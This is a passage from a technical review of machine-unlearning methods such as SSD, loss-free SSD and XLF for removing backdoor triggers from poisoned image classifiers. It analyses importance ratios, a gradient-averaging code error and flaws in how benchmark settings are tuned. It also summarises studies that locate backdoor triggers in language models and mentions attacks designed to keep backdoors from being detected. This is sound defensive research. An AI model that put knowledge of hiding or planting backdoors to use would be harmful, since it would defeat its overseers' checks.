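With $\lambda=1$, the rule still jumps at the threshold, leaving a weight with a ratio of 9 unchanged but shrinking one with a ratio of 11 by over 90%. Setting $\lambda$ equal to $\alpha$ removes the jump. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\alpha$, weights with ratios between the two are multiplied by 1 and don't change, so $\lambda$ becomes the actual threshold. Goel and colleagues found that the two settings have to be tuned together, and tried values of $\lambda$ from a tenth of $\alpha$ to ten times $\alpha$.

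Implementers should work from the equation rather than the pseudocode in the original paper. The pseudocode takes the smaller of the dampened and original weights. For a negative weight, the original is the smaller number, so a literal implementation would never dampen negative weights.

Using the whole training set instead of the retain set saves time, because the owner can compute $I_i(S_{tr})$ once, store it, discard the data and reuse it for every later request. In one test this cut SSD's own computing time by 84%. Foster and colleagues argue that the substitution makes little difference to the result, since the forget set is usually a tiny part of the data.

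SSD moves a weight towards zero, which isn't necessarily the value it would have had without the poison. If the weight also contributes a little to the model's output on clean images, the model loses that contribution, and no later training step restores it. This is one likely cause of the drop in ordinary accuracy that Goel and colleagues measured.

### The first tests

Foster and colleagues tried SSD on three kinds of deletion, none involving poison. They removed whole classes from CIFAR datasets and single people from a collection of celebrity faces; subclasses, such as rockets within a broader class of vehicles; and 100 random images from CIFAR-10.

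To make a ResNet-18 forget the rocket class of CIFAR-100, SSD changed only 1.7% of its weights, or roughly 190,000. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. Fisher Forgetting, an older method, measures the importance of weights in the same way but adds noise to all of them. It also reduced accuracy on rockets to zero, but accuracy on the other classes dropped to 1.2%, and it took about eight hours, compared with two minutes for SSD. This is good evidence that it matters to change only selected weights.

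The random images had no class or pattern in common. A model retrained without them still classified 94.1% of them correctly, because it had learned to recognize frogs and airplanes from other pictures, and SSD came close with 93.6%. But the SSD-edited model's accuracy on the remaining data averaged 88.7%, down from 90.7% before the edit, and varied by several points between random sets. Foster and colleagues list random subsets as an area for future work, since these depend largely on the same weights as the rest of the data. A set of triggered images resembles a class more than it resembles a random set, because every image has the same white pixels and the same label.

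All the CIFAR tests on the ResNet-18 used $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, values found by searching on only two of the classes. The tests on faces, which are much more alike than the CIFAR classes, needed $\alpha=50$ and $\lambda=0.1$.

### Why hidden poison doesn't protect the trigger

SSD averages each weight's importance over all 50,000 training images, 99% of which are clean. The 450 hidden poisoned images of the running example are included and also depend on the trigger weights, but they should add little to how important those weights look for the data the owner wants to keep. In retraining and fine-tuning, a similar influence from the hidden images is enough to make the method fail.

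A simple calculation, which is idealised and doesn't come from the papers, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let $p$ be the poisoned share of the training set. Suppose that a certain weight has an average squared gradient of $a$ on poisoned images and $b$ on clean ones. If the identified poison is a random sample of all the poison, the weight's importance on it is also about $a$, so

$$r=\frac{a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}\;\le\;\frac{1}{p}.$$

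The ratio is highest for a weight that clean images don't use at all, where $b=0$. For such a weight, the ratio is 500 if 0.2% of the data is poisoned, 100 at 1% and 50 at 2%, all far above a threshold of 10. At 1% poison, a weight that clean images also use still passes the threshold if its importance on clean images is less than about an eleventh of its importance on poisoned ones.

The discovery rate doesn't appear in the formula. If the owner finds 50 poisoned images instead of 500, the expected ratio of a trigger weight stays the same, but her estimate of it becomes noisier. This would explain why SSD can work at 10% discovery even though retraining doesn't work at 70%.

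The protection from dilution fails if an attacker poisons more than 10% of the data, because $1/p$ then falls below the threshold of 10 and no trigger weight can pass it. The hidden poison would then prevent the trigger's removal unless the owner lowered $\alpha$ and accepted more damage to the model.

The same calculation shows when the choice between the retain set and the whole training set matters. If the owner has found 50 poisoned images, 450 of the 49,950 images in the retain set are still poisoned. The highest possible ratio for a trigger weight is then 111 with the retain set and 100 with the whole training set, which makes little difference. If she finds all 500, the retain set contains no poison and a pure trigger weight has zero importance on it, so the ratio has no upper limit. With the whole training set, the limit stays at 100. Foster and colleagues' shortcut of using the whole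 training set is therefore harmless when the owner has found little of the poison, but it makes trigger weights stand out less than they could when she has found most of it.

### The ratios in real models

Goel and colleagues plotted the importance ratios of all the weights in two kinds of corrupted model. In the model with a white-pixel trigger, a few weights had extreme ratios, some around 800. In the model corrupted by the label-swapping attack, no ratio reached 200. In that attack, half the images in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, have the other class's label. Goel and colleagues take these results as support for their view that a few weights carry the trigger. They conclude that the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many weights, so SSD can't remove it without damaging the model.

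A ratio of 800 is higher than the idealised calculation allows, even for the smallest attack in the benchmark, so at least one of the calculation's assumptions must be wrong. One possible reason is that the ratio's denominator is the retain set, as Goel and colleagues describe it, which would remove the limit when the owner has found all the poison. Two other reasons are possible, and both affect how far anyone can trust a high ratio.

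Some weights may be used by only one training image. If that image is among the 50 identified, the weight's importance is $a/50$ on the identified poison and $a/50{,}000$ on the whole training set, so its ratio is 1,000. A weight that carries the trigger for all 500 poisoned images has a ratio of only 100. When the owner has found little of the poison, weights that memorise individual images may therefore rank above the trigger weights. SSD must have weakened some trigger weights in the benchmark, since the edited models correctly labelled triggered test images they had never seen, but the histogram alone doesn't show which outliers carried the trigger.

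The comparison between the two attacks has another weakness. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Goel and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data with the trigger but mislabelled 10% for the confusion test. By the calculation above, the larger share alone would cut the highest ratio from 100 to 10. If the histogram comes from those models, part of the difference may come from dilution rather than from how the network stores the two kinds of corruption.

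The CIFAR-100 results don't have this problem, because both attacks there affected 1% of the data. SSD still removed the trigger but not the confusion, which favours Goel and colleagues' explanation. Their explanation is also plausible because a cat labelled "dog" has no feature that sets it apart from a correctly labelled cat, so the weights that respond to it are mostly those the model needs for all cats.

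### Averaging before squaring

The second reason for high ratios is an error in the code. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, found that the original SSD program averages the gradients over a batch of images and then squares the result, instead of squaring each example's gradient first. Batch averages are easy to get with standard software, while individual gradients are slow to compute. Van de Ven found the same shortcut in popular libraries for Elastic Weight Consolidation.

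The change affects the dilution calculation a great deal. Take again a weight that clean images don't use, and assume that every poisoned image has the same gradient $g$ for it. A batch containing only poison has a squared average of $g^2$. In a batch of $B$ random training images, the average is $g$ times the poisoned share of the batch. The expected square of that share is $p^2+p(1-p)/B$, so

$$r=\frac{1}{p^2+p(1-p)/B}.$$

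If Goel and colleagues computed importance in batches of 512, as they did for training, the highest ratios would be as follows.

| Poisoned share | Squaring each example | Squaring the batch average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | about 127,000 |
| 1% | 100 | about 8,400 |
| 2% | 50 | about 2,300 |

A ratio of 800 is well below the limits in the last column. Real poisoned images won't have identical gradients, so real ratios should be well below these limits. Batch averaging can also inflate the ratios of weights unrelated to the trigger, because gradients cancel less in one batch of 50 identified images than in batches of 512.

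So a threshold of 10 is not equally strict in the two versions. Lanyon and colleagues compared them on class deletion, using 75 separately trained ResNet-18 models for each dataset, and kept $\alpha=10$ for both. The standard deviation of accuracy on the forgotten class across models was about 0.3 percentage points with the original code and about 21 points with the corrected code. Lanyon and colleagues describe the corrected version as more stable overall, but it was much less stable on this measure. This may be because correct squaring produces much lower ratios, so too few weights pass the old threshold in some models. By the formulas above, deleting a class that makes up 5% of the data gives a highest ratio of 20 with the corrected code and about 300 with the original code and their batches of 64. Lanyon and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected version still needs its threshold tuned.

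van de Ven reached a similar conclusion about Elastic Weight Consolidation. On a simple digit-recognition task, all the ways of computing importance gave about 99% accuracy at their best settings, but the best setting for the batch version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. On a harder task built from CIFAR-10, the exact version was also slightly more accurate, at 84.9% against 83.4%. He advises researchers not to copy settings from another paper unless they know that the code computes importance in the same way. With SSD, people still carry the settings over. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) squares the gradient of each record separately, but keeps the threshold of 10 and the dampening constant of 1.

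### Where other studies have found backdoors

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) found neurons that respond only to the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues had noticed, in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored face-recognition network, so its defence removes neurons that are dormant on clean images. In all three networks tested, the attack's success rate fell sharply once enough of these neurons were removed. The defence needs clean images and no poisoned ones, whereas SSD needs poisoned images and can tolerate a contaminated training set.

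An attacker who expects this defence can try to spread the backdoor out. The same paper describes a pruning-aware attack, and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that common attacks leave recognisable backdoor neurons but presents a new attack designed to avoid leaving them. The evidence that backdoors are concentrated therefore comes from attackers who weren't trying to spread them out.

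Results in language models are more mixed. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors that its developers added during training. Certain trigger words make the model continue an English prompt in another language. By copying internal activity from one run of the model into another, the researchers located the representation of the trigger in early layers, 7.5% to 25% of the way through the network. But many of the attention heads involved (components that move information between words) also handle the output language in ordinary text.

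SSD leaves a weight alone if clean text relies on it about as much as triggered text does, because its importance ratio is then close to 1. Lowering the threshold enough to include such shared weights would damage the model's ordinary use of language. An edit would instead have to disable the backdoor at an earlier point, where the model recognises the trigger words, and it would work only if the weights there had little other use.

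Different parts of a model can also be involved in recognising the trigger and producing the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke the activity of the Gaperon models into separate features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, individual features could detect a trigger almost perfectly, but how well a feature did this was a poor predictor of whether it changed the output. A search for neurons that activate on the trigger may therefore find ones that have little effect on the behaviour. Gradient-based importance should be less prone to this mistake because it measures the effect on the loss, though only for very small changes to one weight at a time.

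Some backdoors may not depend on a small set of model parts. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) found that in models that reason through internal vectors instead of words, no single attention head had a causal effect above 0.03, compared with 0.90 for a backdoor in an ordinary language model.

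## Importance estimates that resist outliers

SSD divides a weight's estimated importance on the identified poison by its estimated importance on the whole training set, so the ratio is far too large if the second estimate is far too small. Suppose the true importances are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. The ratio is 0.01, so the model uses the weight mainly for ordinary images and SSD leaves it unchanged. If the training set estimate is $10^{-8}$ instead, the ratio is 100. With a selection threshold of 10 and a dampening constant of 1, SSD then multiplies the weight by 0.01, even though the model needs it for ordinary images.

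Such errors are more likely to occur in large networks. If one weight in 100,000 has a denominator this wrong, a ResNet-18 has about 110 such weights.

Schoepf and colleagues designed XLF, the importance estimate in *Potion*, to resist these outliers. It derives from a continual learning method and differs from its immediate predecessor in one exponent.

### Where tiny denominators come from

The loss itself is one source of outliers, because importance based on it reflects the model's confidence as well as its use of a weight. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the correct class's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that class. If the model gives the correct class, frog, a probability of 99%, the gradient is −0.01 and its square is $10^{-4}$. For a second frog image at 99.99%, the square is $10^{-8}$. A weight that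 feeds the frog score therefore looks 10,000 times less important on the second image, even though the score depends on it just as much. An average over a whole training set varies less, because the few images with low-confidence predictions dominate it.

The batch-averaging error that Lanyon and colleagues found makes this problem worse. If a weight is unrelated to the trigger and its gradients average to zero on any kind of image, its importance ratio should be 1. With one batch of 50 identified images and training batches of 512, the error raises its typical ratio to about 10, the usual threshold.

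### From the loss to the output

*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) measures a weight's importance by how much the network's output, rather than the loss, changes when the weight changes. Like Elastic Weight Consolidation, the method was meant to protect what a network has already learned while it learns a new task. Aljundi and colleagues argue that using the output avoids the near-zero gradients, because training minimizes the loss but not the output.

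Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for an image $x$, a vector with one number per class. If one weight $\theta_i$ changes by a small amount, the output changes by roughly that amount times the derivative $\partial f/\partial\theta_i$. The size of the derivative therefore shows how sensitive the output is to that weight. But the output has many components, and a separate backward pass for each would mean 100 passes for CIFAR-100. Aljundi and colleagues instead use the squared length of the output vector, $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2=\sum_c f_c(x)^2$, which is a single number and needs only one pass. The importance of a weight on a set $D$ is then

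$$\Omega_i(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

To test whether the shortcut hurts performance, they taught a network to recognise flowers and then either birds or indoor scenes, with three runs of each. Accuracy on flowers fell by an average of 0.51 percentage points when they used the full output vector and 0.50 points when they used the squared length. Removing a trigger doesn't require the square, which they chose because it simplifies the mathematics and links the method to Hebb's rule, the idea in neuroscience that connections strengthen between neurons that fire together.

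The formula also needs no labels. When Aljundi and colleagues computed importance on unlabelled test images instead of training images, forgetting was about the same. In another experiment, they protected only the weights important for one species of flower while the network learned a sequence of eight tasks. Accuracy on that species fell by 2%, compared with 8% for flowers as a whole. Unlearning depends on this specificity because it also has to find the weights that matter for one narrow group of images.

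There is a cost to reducing the output to its length. Differentiating the square gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\lVert f\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}=2\sum_c f_c\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial\theta_i},$$

so each class counts in proportion to its current score. Suppose a triggered frog has an airplane score of 10 and a frog score of 1. A weight that raises the airplane score counts ten times as much as one that lowers the frog score by the same amount. If part of the backdoor works by suppressing the correct answer, this measure could largely miss it. The flower experiments can't rule that out, because they measured how well the network kept old skills.

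Rare images pose another problem because, as Aljundi and colleagues acknowledge, a weight gets low importance if it affects only inputs that are scarce in the sample. A weight that matters only for a few images of unusual frogs therefore has very low importance in SSD's denominator. If one of the identified images also uses that weight, the weight's ratio can be very high. Editing it can then harm the model on those frogs, even though the average is correct.

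### Loss-free SSD

*Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) replaces the Fisher importance in SSD with this estimate and keeps the rules for selecting and dampening weights. The result is loss-free SSD, or LF.

Foster and colleagues were considering cases where labels are hard to get, such as a catalogue of copyrighted images that may or may not have been in the training data. For a backdoor, the label adds little because the poisoned model already gives triggered images the attacker's label. An owner could perhaps also use unlabelled triggered images found after deployment.

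LF takes the absolute value of each gradient, whereas Fisher importance squares it, so LF's ratios are less extreme. This square is separate from the one in the output length. Suppose 1% of the training data is poisoned and a weight's gradient is ten times as large on poisoned images as on clean ones. By the dilution calculation for SSD, its Fisher ratio is about 50. With absolute values, the ratio is about 9, just below a threshold of 10. A weight that clean images don't use at all still has a ratio of 100.

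The same change limits the distortion from averaging over batches. In their compute estimate, Foster and colleagues count one backward pass per batch, which suggests that LF also averages gradients within a batch before taking their size. For the unrelated weight in the earlier example, this would inflate the ratio by a factor of about 3 instead of 10. For a pure trigger weight, whose gradients all have the same sign, the highest ratio at 1% poison stays at 100, compared with about 8,400 for squared averages over batches of 512.

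Foster and colleagues tested LF on unpoisoned data, using the same kinds of deletion that the original SSD was tested on. When the task was to remove the "lamp" class of CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-18, both methods reduced accuracy on lamps to zero. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.39% to 76.36% with LF and to 76.08% with SSD. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, accuracy on lamps was still 36.89% after SSD but zero after LF.

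LF doesn't always preserve accuracy better than SSD. When the ResNet-18 was made to forget babies, a subclass within a broader class, accuracy on the remaining images fell from 82.45% to 78.93% with LF and to 79.25% with SSD. LF's settings did carry over better to the face collection, where it used the same threshold of 10 and dampening constant of 1 as for CIFAR-100 classes, whereas SSD needed 50 and 0.1. Accuracy on the other faces was 98.15% with LF and 98.42% with SSD.

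The threshold still matters a great deal. The table shows the results when Foster and colleagues varied it for the rocket class of CIFAR-100. Before the edit, accuracy was 80.90% on rockets and 76.27% on the other classes.

| Selection threshold $\alpha$ | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.87% | 0% |
| 5 | 74.72% | 0% |
| 10 | 75.67% | 0% |
| 25 | 76.10% | 0% |
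| 50 | 76.32% | 71.88% |

The method works well with a threshold between 5 and 25, and the exact value makes little difference within that range. At 50, most of the knowledge about rockets survives. Rockets make up 1% of the training set, so by the dilution calculation a weight passes this threshold only if its average gradient on other images is less than about a hundredth of its average gradient on rockets. At 1, every weight that matters even slightly more for rockets than for the rest passes. A weight with a ratio of 1.2 still keeps 83% of its value, but so many small changes at once destroy the model. An owner who doesn't know the usable range in advance can easily choose a threshold that is too high or too low.

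### Removing the square from the output length

XLF uses the length of the output itself. A general version with an exponent $w$ covers both estimates:

$$\Omega_i^{(w)}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x)\rVert^w}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

Setting $w=2$ gives LF and $w=1$ gives XLF. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\,\lVert f\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}=2\,\lVert f\rVert\,\frac{\partial\,\lVert f\rVert}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

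The factor of 2 cancels when SSD divides one importance by another, but the output length doesn't, because it varies from image to image. LF therefore weights each image in the average in proportion to the length of its output. If changing a model parameter alters the output lengths of two images by the same amount, XLF counts the images equally, while LF counts an image with output length 20 four times as much as one with length 5.

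LF could select a weight that the model needs. Suppose poisoned images have outputs of length 20, and the only clean images that use the weight are hard ones with outputs of length 5. If the weight's XLF ratio is 3, its LF ratio is about 12. With a threshold of 10, LF dampens the weight but XLF does not.

However, if every clean image had an output length of 5, nearly all the LF ratios would be too high by the same factor. Raising the threshold fourfold would then select the same weights as XLF. The exponent changes how the weights rank only if different weights matter for images with different output lengths.

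XLF also can't separate weights that memorise a single identified image from those that encode the trigger. The same gradient appears in the numerator and denominator of the memorising weights' ratio, so its size cancels and the ratio stays at 1,000 with either exponent.

### Logits or probabilities

How much the exponent matters depends on what the network outputs. Logits, the scores a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities, can be any size, so their output length has no upper limit. Foster and colleagues' formula doesn't specify whether the network's output is logits or probabilities. Image classifiers written with the programming library PyTorch normally return logits, because its standard cross-entropy loss expects them.

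Part of a logit vector's length has no effect on the prediction. For example, a vector of ten logits, with one equal to 10 and the others 0, has a length of 10. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but increases the length to about 21. LF would therefore give an image with the shifted logits more than twice the weight of an image with the original ones, even though the predictions are identical. XLF removes that extra factor, although the shift still affects how much each class contributes to the gradient. This is a good argument for XLF whether or not any ratio is extreme.

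The effect is much smaller with probabilities. A list of $C$ probabilities that add up to one has a length between $1/\sqrt{C}$, when the model is completely unsure, and 1, when it is certain. The LF and XLF ratios for a weight can then differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{C}$, which is about 3.2 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for CIFAR-100. After training, the model is confident about most training images, so most lengths would be close to 1 and the two estimates would nearly agree. A small change in a weight also barely changes the probabilities when the model is nearly certain, so the tiny gradients that Aljundi and colleagues wanted to avoid would return.

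XLF does not fully address the error of 10,000 in the opening example, whether the outputs are probabilities or logits. With probabilities, the exponent can't change a ratio by nearly that much. With logits, output lengths would have to vary by a similar factor, which is unlikely in an ordinary classifier. XLF does not correct a denominator that is wrong for some other reason.

### The toy experiment

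To illustrate the effect of the exponent, Schoepf and colleagues compare $w=0.5$, 1, 2 and 3 using random outputs drawn from a uniform distribution. Larger exponents stretch the upper tail.

If each output lies between 0 and 1, the longest possible vector is $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, times as long as a typical one, regardless of the number of classes. Raising the lengths to the power $w$ changes this ratio to 1.3, 1.7, 3 and 5.2 for the four exponents.

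Each image's gradient has a weight proportional to $\lVert f\rVert^{w-1}$ in the importance average. Compared with an image whose output has length 5, one whose output has length 20 counts half as much at $w=0.5$, the same at 1, four times as much at 2 and sixteen times as much at 3. A smaller exponent isn't always safer, because below 1, images with very short outputs start to dominate and could become outliers themselves. An exponent of 1 is the natural choice because the weight then doesn't depend on output length.

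The experiment supports the claim that higher powers produce longer tails, but this would be true of any positive numbers that vary. Because it uses random outputs, with no trigger and no trained weights, it can't show that the model needs the weights in LF's tail, or that the trigger weights stay in the tail when the exponent falls to 1.

### Trigger weights are outliers too

SSD works because a few weights have unusually high ratios, so an estimate that removed every outlier would also hide the trigger. Capping all ratios at 5, for example, would leave none above a threshold of 10. Most images barely use any given specialised weight, so if the estimate used the median, a standard way to resist outliers, the weight's importance over the training set would be close to zero. Its ratio would then be very large whether it served the trigger or rockets.

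Adding a small constant to the denominator is a simpler safeguard. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* adds 0.01 in a separate Fisher-based method, which estimates the effect of removing one record. In the opening example, adding $10^{-4}$ to the faulty denominator would bring the ratio back from 100 to about 0.01. But if a real trigger weight had an importance of $10^{-4}$ on the poison and $10^{-6}$ on the training set, the same constant would reduce its ratio from 100 to about 1, and SSD would leave the trigger in place. The right constant depends on the scale of the importances, which differs between networks and perhaps between layers.

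XLF avoids this choice, but its shorter tail doesn't prove that it separates the trigger from noise better. If it only compressed the scale, moving every ratio closer to 1 while keeping the weights in the same order, an owner who lowered the threshold to match would edit the same weights. The edit would be milder, because SSD shrinks a weight less when its ratio is lower. With a dampening constant of 1, a weight whose ratio fell from 100 to 10 would keep 10% of its value instead of 1%. That could reduce damage to the model without improving the choice of weights.

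A direct test would select the same number of weights with each estimate, dampen them equally and compare the results. If XLF still did less damage, the reason would be its better choice of weights.

### How XLF compares with LF

Schoepf and colleagues compared the two estimates using PTN, their automatic search for the selection threshold. Averaged over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three amounts of poison, and discovery rates from a single poisoned image to all of them, XLF healed 93.72% of the poison and LF 92.49%. Model damage was 1.41 percentage points with XLF and 2.62 with LF. Because both estimates went through the same search, one badly chosen threshold can't explain the difference.

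XLF healed only slightly more than LF, but it cut the accuracy loss by almost half. This could be because LF edits some weights the model needs, or equally because XLF makes a milder edit. LF and the search had already produced most of the improvement over the original SSD, which averaged 83.41% healing and a 5.68-point loss in accuracy. Dropping the square contributed only 1.2 of the 10.3 points gained in healing and about 1.2 of the 4.3 points saved in accuracy.

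On vision transformers, LF sometimes does better than XLF. In one test on Imagenette, a dataset of ten easily distinguished kinds of photograph, the owner had found only one image poisoned with the BadNets trigger. LF healed 81.25% and XLF healed 72.23%.

With only one identified example, the length of its output multiplies the numerator of every LF ratio by the same amount. The LF and XLF numerators are otherwise identical, so any difference in how the two methods rank the weights must come from the denominator, where LF gives more weight to training images with long outputs. That may have helped in this case. Alternatively, the common factor may have strengthened LF's dampening, which would help if XLF had weakened the trigger without removing it. A nine-point gap in one case doesn't outweigh the CIFAR averages, but it does show that XLF isn't the better estimate in every setting.

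### Importance estimates in later work

Several recent methods still use Fisher importance. *FiCABU* (2025), which adapts SSD for small devices, says squared gradients remain popular because they take little compute and are often good enough. *FairGU* (2026) applies Fisher-based selection and dampening to social networks, using an importance measure that also accounts for connections between people. The warning about tiny denominators still applies to these methods wherever they compare importance on the forget set with importance on the full data.

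*Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (Malekmohammadi, 2025) aims to remove sensitive information, such as passwords or credit card numbers, by updating only the weights with the highest curvature. These are the weights with the largest values on the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Ranking weights by curvature alone involves no division, so a tiny denominator can't push a weight to the top. But a weight can have high curvature because the whole task depends on it. Without comparing poisoned and ordinary images, a trigger weight and a weight needed to recognise frogs could look equally important.

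## Why ordinary tuning misleads when the data are contaminated

An owner who uses XLF, or any other importance estimate, still has to choose the selection threshold. The usual method is to try several values, measure the results and keep the best. When the data contain hidden poison, those measurements can be wrong.

### What happens as the threshold falls

At a very high threshold, no weight has a large enough importance ratio, so the edit changes nothing. The model still classifies the identified poisoned images as airplanes, and its accuracy on ordinary images is unchanged. As the threshold falls, the edit reaches the weights that carry the trigger, and poison-label accuracy on the identified images drops sharply. If the threshold falls further, the edit also weakens weights that the model needs for ordinary images, and accuracy on those drops sharply too, which is called over-forgetting.

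The usable thresholds lie between the two collapses, and they differ from task to task. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tested an unpoisoned ResNet-18 in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*. SSD needed a threshold between about 10 and 80 to forget rockets as a class of their own, but between 5 and 25 to forget the same images as part of a broader class. A fixed threshold can therefore badly damage the model. When SSD removed the "baby" class with the threshold that suited other classes, accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 76.38% to 44.05%.

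In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues write the choice of threshold as an optimisation problem. Let $A_f(\alpha)$ be the poison-label accuracy on the forget set after an edit with threshold $\alpha$, and $A_r(\alpha)$ the accuracy on the retain set. An infinite threshold leaves the model unedited, so the ideal threshold solves

$$\max_{\alpha}\; w_f\,\big[A_f(\infty)-A_f(\alpha)\big]+(1-w_f)\,\big[A_r(\alpha)-A_r(\infty)\big],$$

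where $w_f$, between 0 and 1, sets how much unlearning counts relative to protecting the model. The first bracket is the drop in poison-label accuracy. To measure it properly, the owner would need all the poison, and every poison label would have to be wrong. The second bracket is the change in ordinary accuracy, which she can measure only on correctly labelled data.

### How the benchmark chose its settings

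Goel and colleagues found that choosing settings by validation accuracy alone doesn't work. Triggered inputs are a tiny part of what a model sees, so a setting that leaves the trigger in place can easily score best. Clean-label accuracy on the identified poison would be a better guide, but the owner may not know the correct labels. They therefore counted changed predictions instead and gave them the same weight as validation accuracy:

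$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\,\text{Acc}_{\text{val}}(M_u)+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{|S_f|}\sum_{x\in S_f}\mathbf{1}\big[M_u(x)\neq M_o(x)\big].$$

For SSD, they combined ten thresholds with five dampening constants each and kept the best of these 50 settings separately for each combination of dataset, amount of poison and discovery rate. Two datasets, three amounts and ten rates make 60 combinations, or 3,000 edited models before any repeats. Some settings are duplicates, because a dampening constant above the threshold becomes the actual threshold. For example, a threshold of 10 with a constant of 100 gives the same edit as 100 with 100. By this reasoning, only 39 of the 50 settings are distinct.

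SSD removed the trigger at every discovery rate with some settings but did little with others. Goel and colleagues also plotted clean-label accuracy on triggered images against ordinary accuracy for each setting at a 50% discovery rate. The two accuracies tended to rise together, but only a few of the settings with the highest ordinary accuracy removed the trigger. This surprised them, but it may be because over-forgetting sharply lowers both accuracies, while an edit that barely changes the model preserves both its ordinary accuracy and the trigger.

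SCRUB has a constant that balances its distillation loss against its training loss. Among the eight values tested, the choice made much less difference at 50% discovery than tuning did for SSD, and good settings didn't sacrifice ordinary accuracy. This is of little use to an owner, since SCRUB largely leaves the trigger in place at that rate.

### Judging the hidden poison from the identified poison

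The score counts changed predictions only on the identified images. The running example has 50 of these, of which about 45 have a wrong label. Even if the edit corrects all 45, the trigger could still work on up to about 6% of other images, at 95% confidence.

That calculation treats the 50 images as a fresh sample, but SSD has already used them to choose which weights to change. An edit that mostly weakens weights memorising those images could change their predicted labels and leave much of the trigger intact. The owner could hold out 20 of the 50 for testing and compute importance from the other 30, though the estimate would be noisier. She can't do this with only one identified image. Schoepf and colleagues consider this uncertainty unavoidable for any unlearning method, because only finding more of the poison can reduce it.

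### Poisoned images with the right label

In CIFAR-10, every poisoned image is labeled "airplane", which should be the correct label for about a tenth of them. Removing the trigger shouldn't change the model's predictions for those images.

But the score rewards any changed prediction, even a wrong one. About five of the 50 identified images really are airplanes, and a perfectly healed model still labels them as airplanes. It therefore changes only about 45 predictions and gets about 90% on that half of the score. To reach 100%, the edited model has to misclassify the five airplanes. Because the two halves count equally, the tuning rule will accept a loss of up to 10 points of validation accuracy to get those five errors. In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the large accuracy drops in the benchmark's SSD results.

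The numbers fit CIFAR-10 well, where SSD lost 8.94 points on average, but they fit CIFAR-100 less well. Only about one poisoned image in a hundred belongs to class zero in CIFAR-100, so the rule should give up at most about one point, but SSD lost 3.25. Something else must have contributed, such as weights that serve both the trigger and ordinary images.

Chance makes the problem worse when the forget set is small. In the smallest attack, discovering 10% of the poisoned data gives a forget set of ten images. There is about a 26% chance that at least two of them are airplanes, and with two, the rule would allow a loss of up to 20 points. This could explain the occasional drops of up to 20 points that Schoepf and colleagues note in SSD's results.

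The PCam results fit this explanation less well. With two classes, the poison label could already be correct for about half of the poisoned scans. A broken model that always predicts the other class would then change every prediction on the poisoned scans and still get half of the validation data right, for a score of 75%. A fully healed model would change only half of those predictions, so it could score at most 75%. Yet SSD restored clean-label accuracy on PCam. Either most of the poisoned scans came from the other class, or none of SSD's settings produced such a broken model.

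Two results in *Potion* support the explanation. When the automatic search pushed poison-label accuracy on CIFAR-10 below about 10%, it did so by damaging the model. The other result comes from the case where the owner has found all the poison. There, SSD healed 85.89% of the poison and lost 4.07 points of accuracy with the benchmark's settings, but healed 91.95% and lost 2.32 points with the automatic search. No hidden poison could distort these measurements, so the likely causes of the gap are the reward for damage and the coarse grid of settings.

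For photographs, the owner can fix this fault by labeling her 50 images by hand and measuring clean-label accuracy directly, because anyone who can spot white pixels on a picture of a frog can also see that it is a frog. Scans of lymph nodes would need an expert to label them. Schoepf and colleagues also think the problem comes mainly from the benchmark's design, since a real attacker gains nothing by poisoning images that already belong to the target class.

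### Healing that looks like damage

Of the 450 hidden poisoned images in the running example, about 45 are real airplanes, and the other 405 have a wrong label. Before the edit, the model labels these 405 images "airplane", which counts as correct because it matches the dataset. After the edit removes the trigger, the model labels a frog "frog", which counts as an error because the dataset label is still "airplane". Measured accuracy on the retain set falls by 405/49,950, or 0.81 percentage points, even though the model has only improved.

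The size of this false damage depends on how much poison the data contain and how much of it the owner has found. The table gives the drop, in percentage points, for a perfectly healed CIFAR-10 model.

| Poisoned share | 10% discovered | 50% discovered | 90% discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 2% | 1.62 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

Real damage can be of similar size. XLF causes an average drop of 1.41 points, so an owner who saw a 2.2-point drop on her retain set couldn't tell how much of it was harmless.

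Schoepf and colleagues argue that false damage leads the owner to choose overly cautious settings. With equal weights, however, the false damage is too small to make the rule reject unlearning altogether, because removing the trigger completely gains about 90 points on the identified images and loses 0.81 on the retain set.

False damage can still affect which edit the rule chooses when two edits do equally well on the identified images. Suppose one edit heals all the hidden poison and another heals only half. The second will appear about 0.4 points more accurate on the retain set, so if the two are otherwise equal, the rule will choose it and leave half of the hidden poison working.

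### If the owner has some clean images

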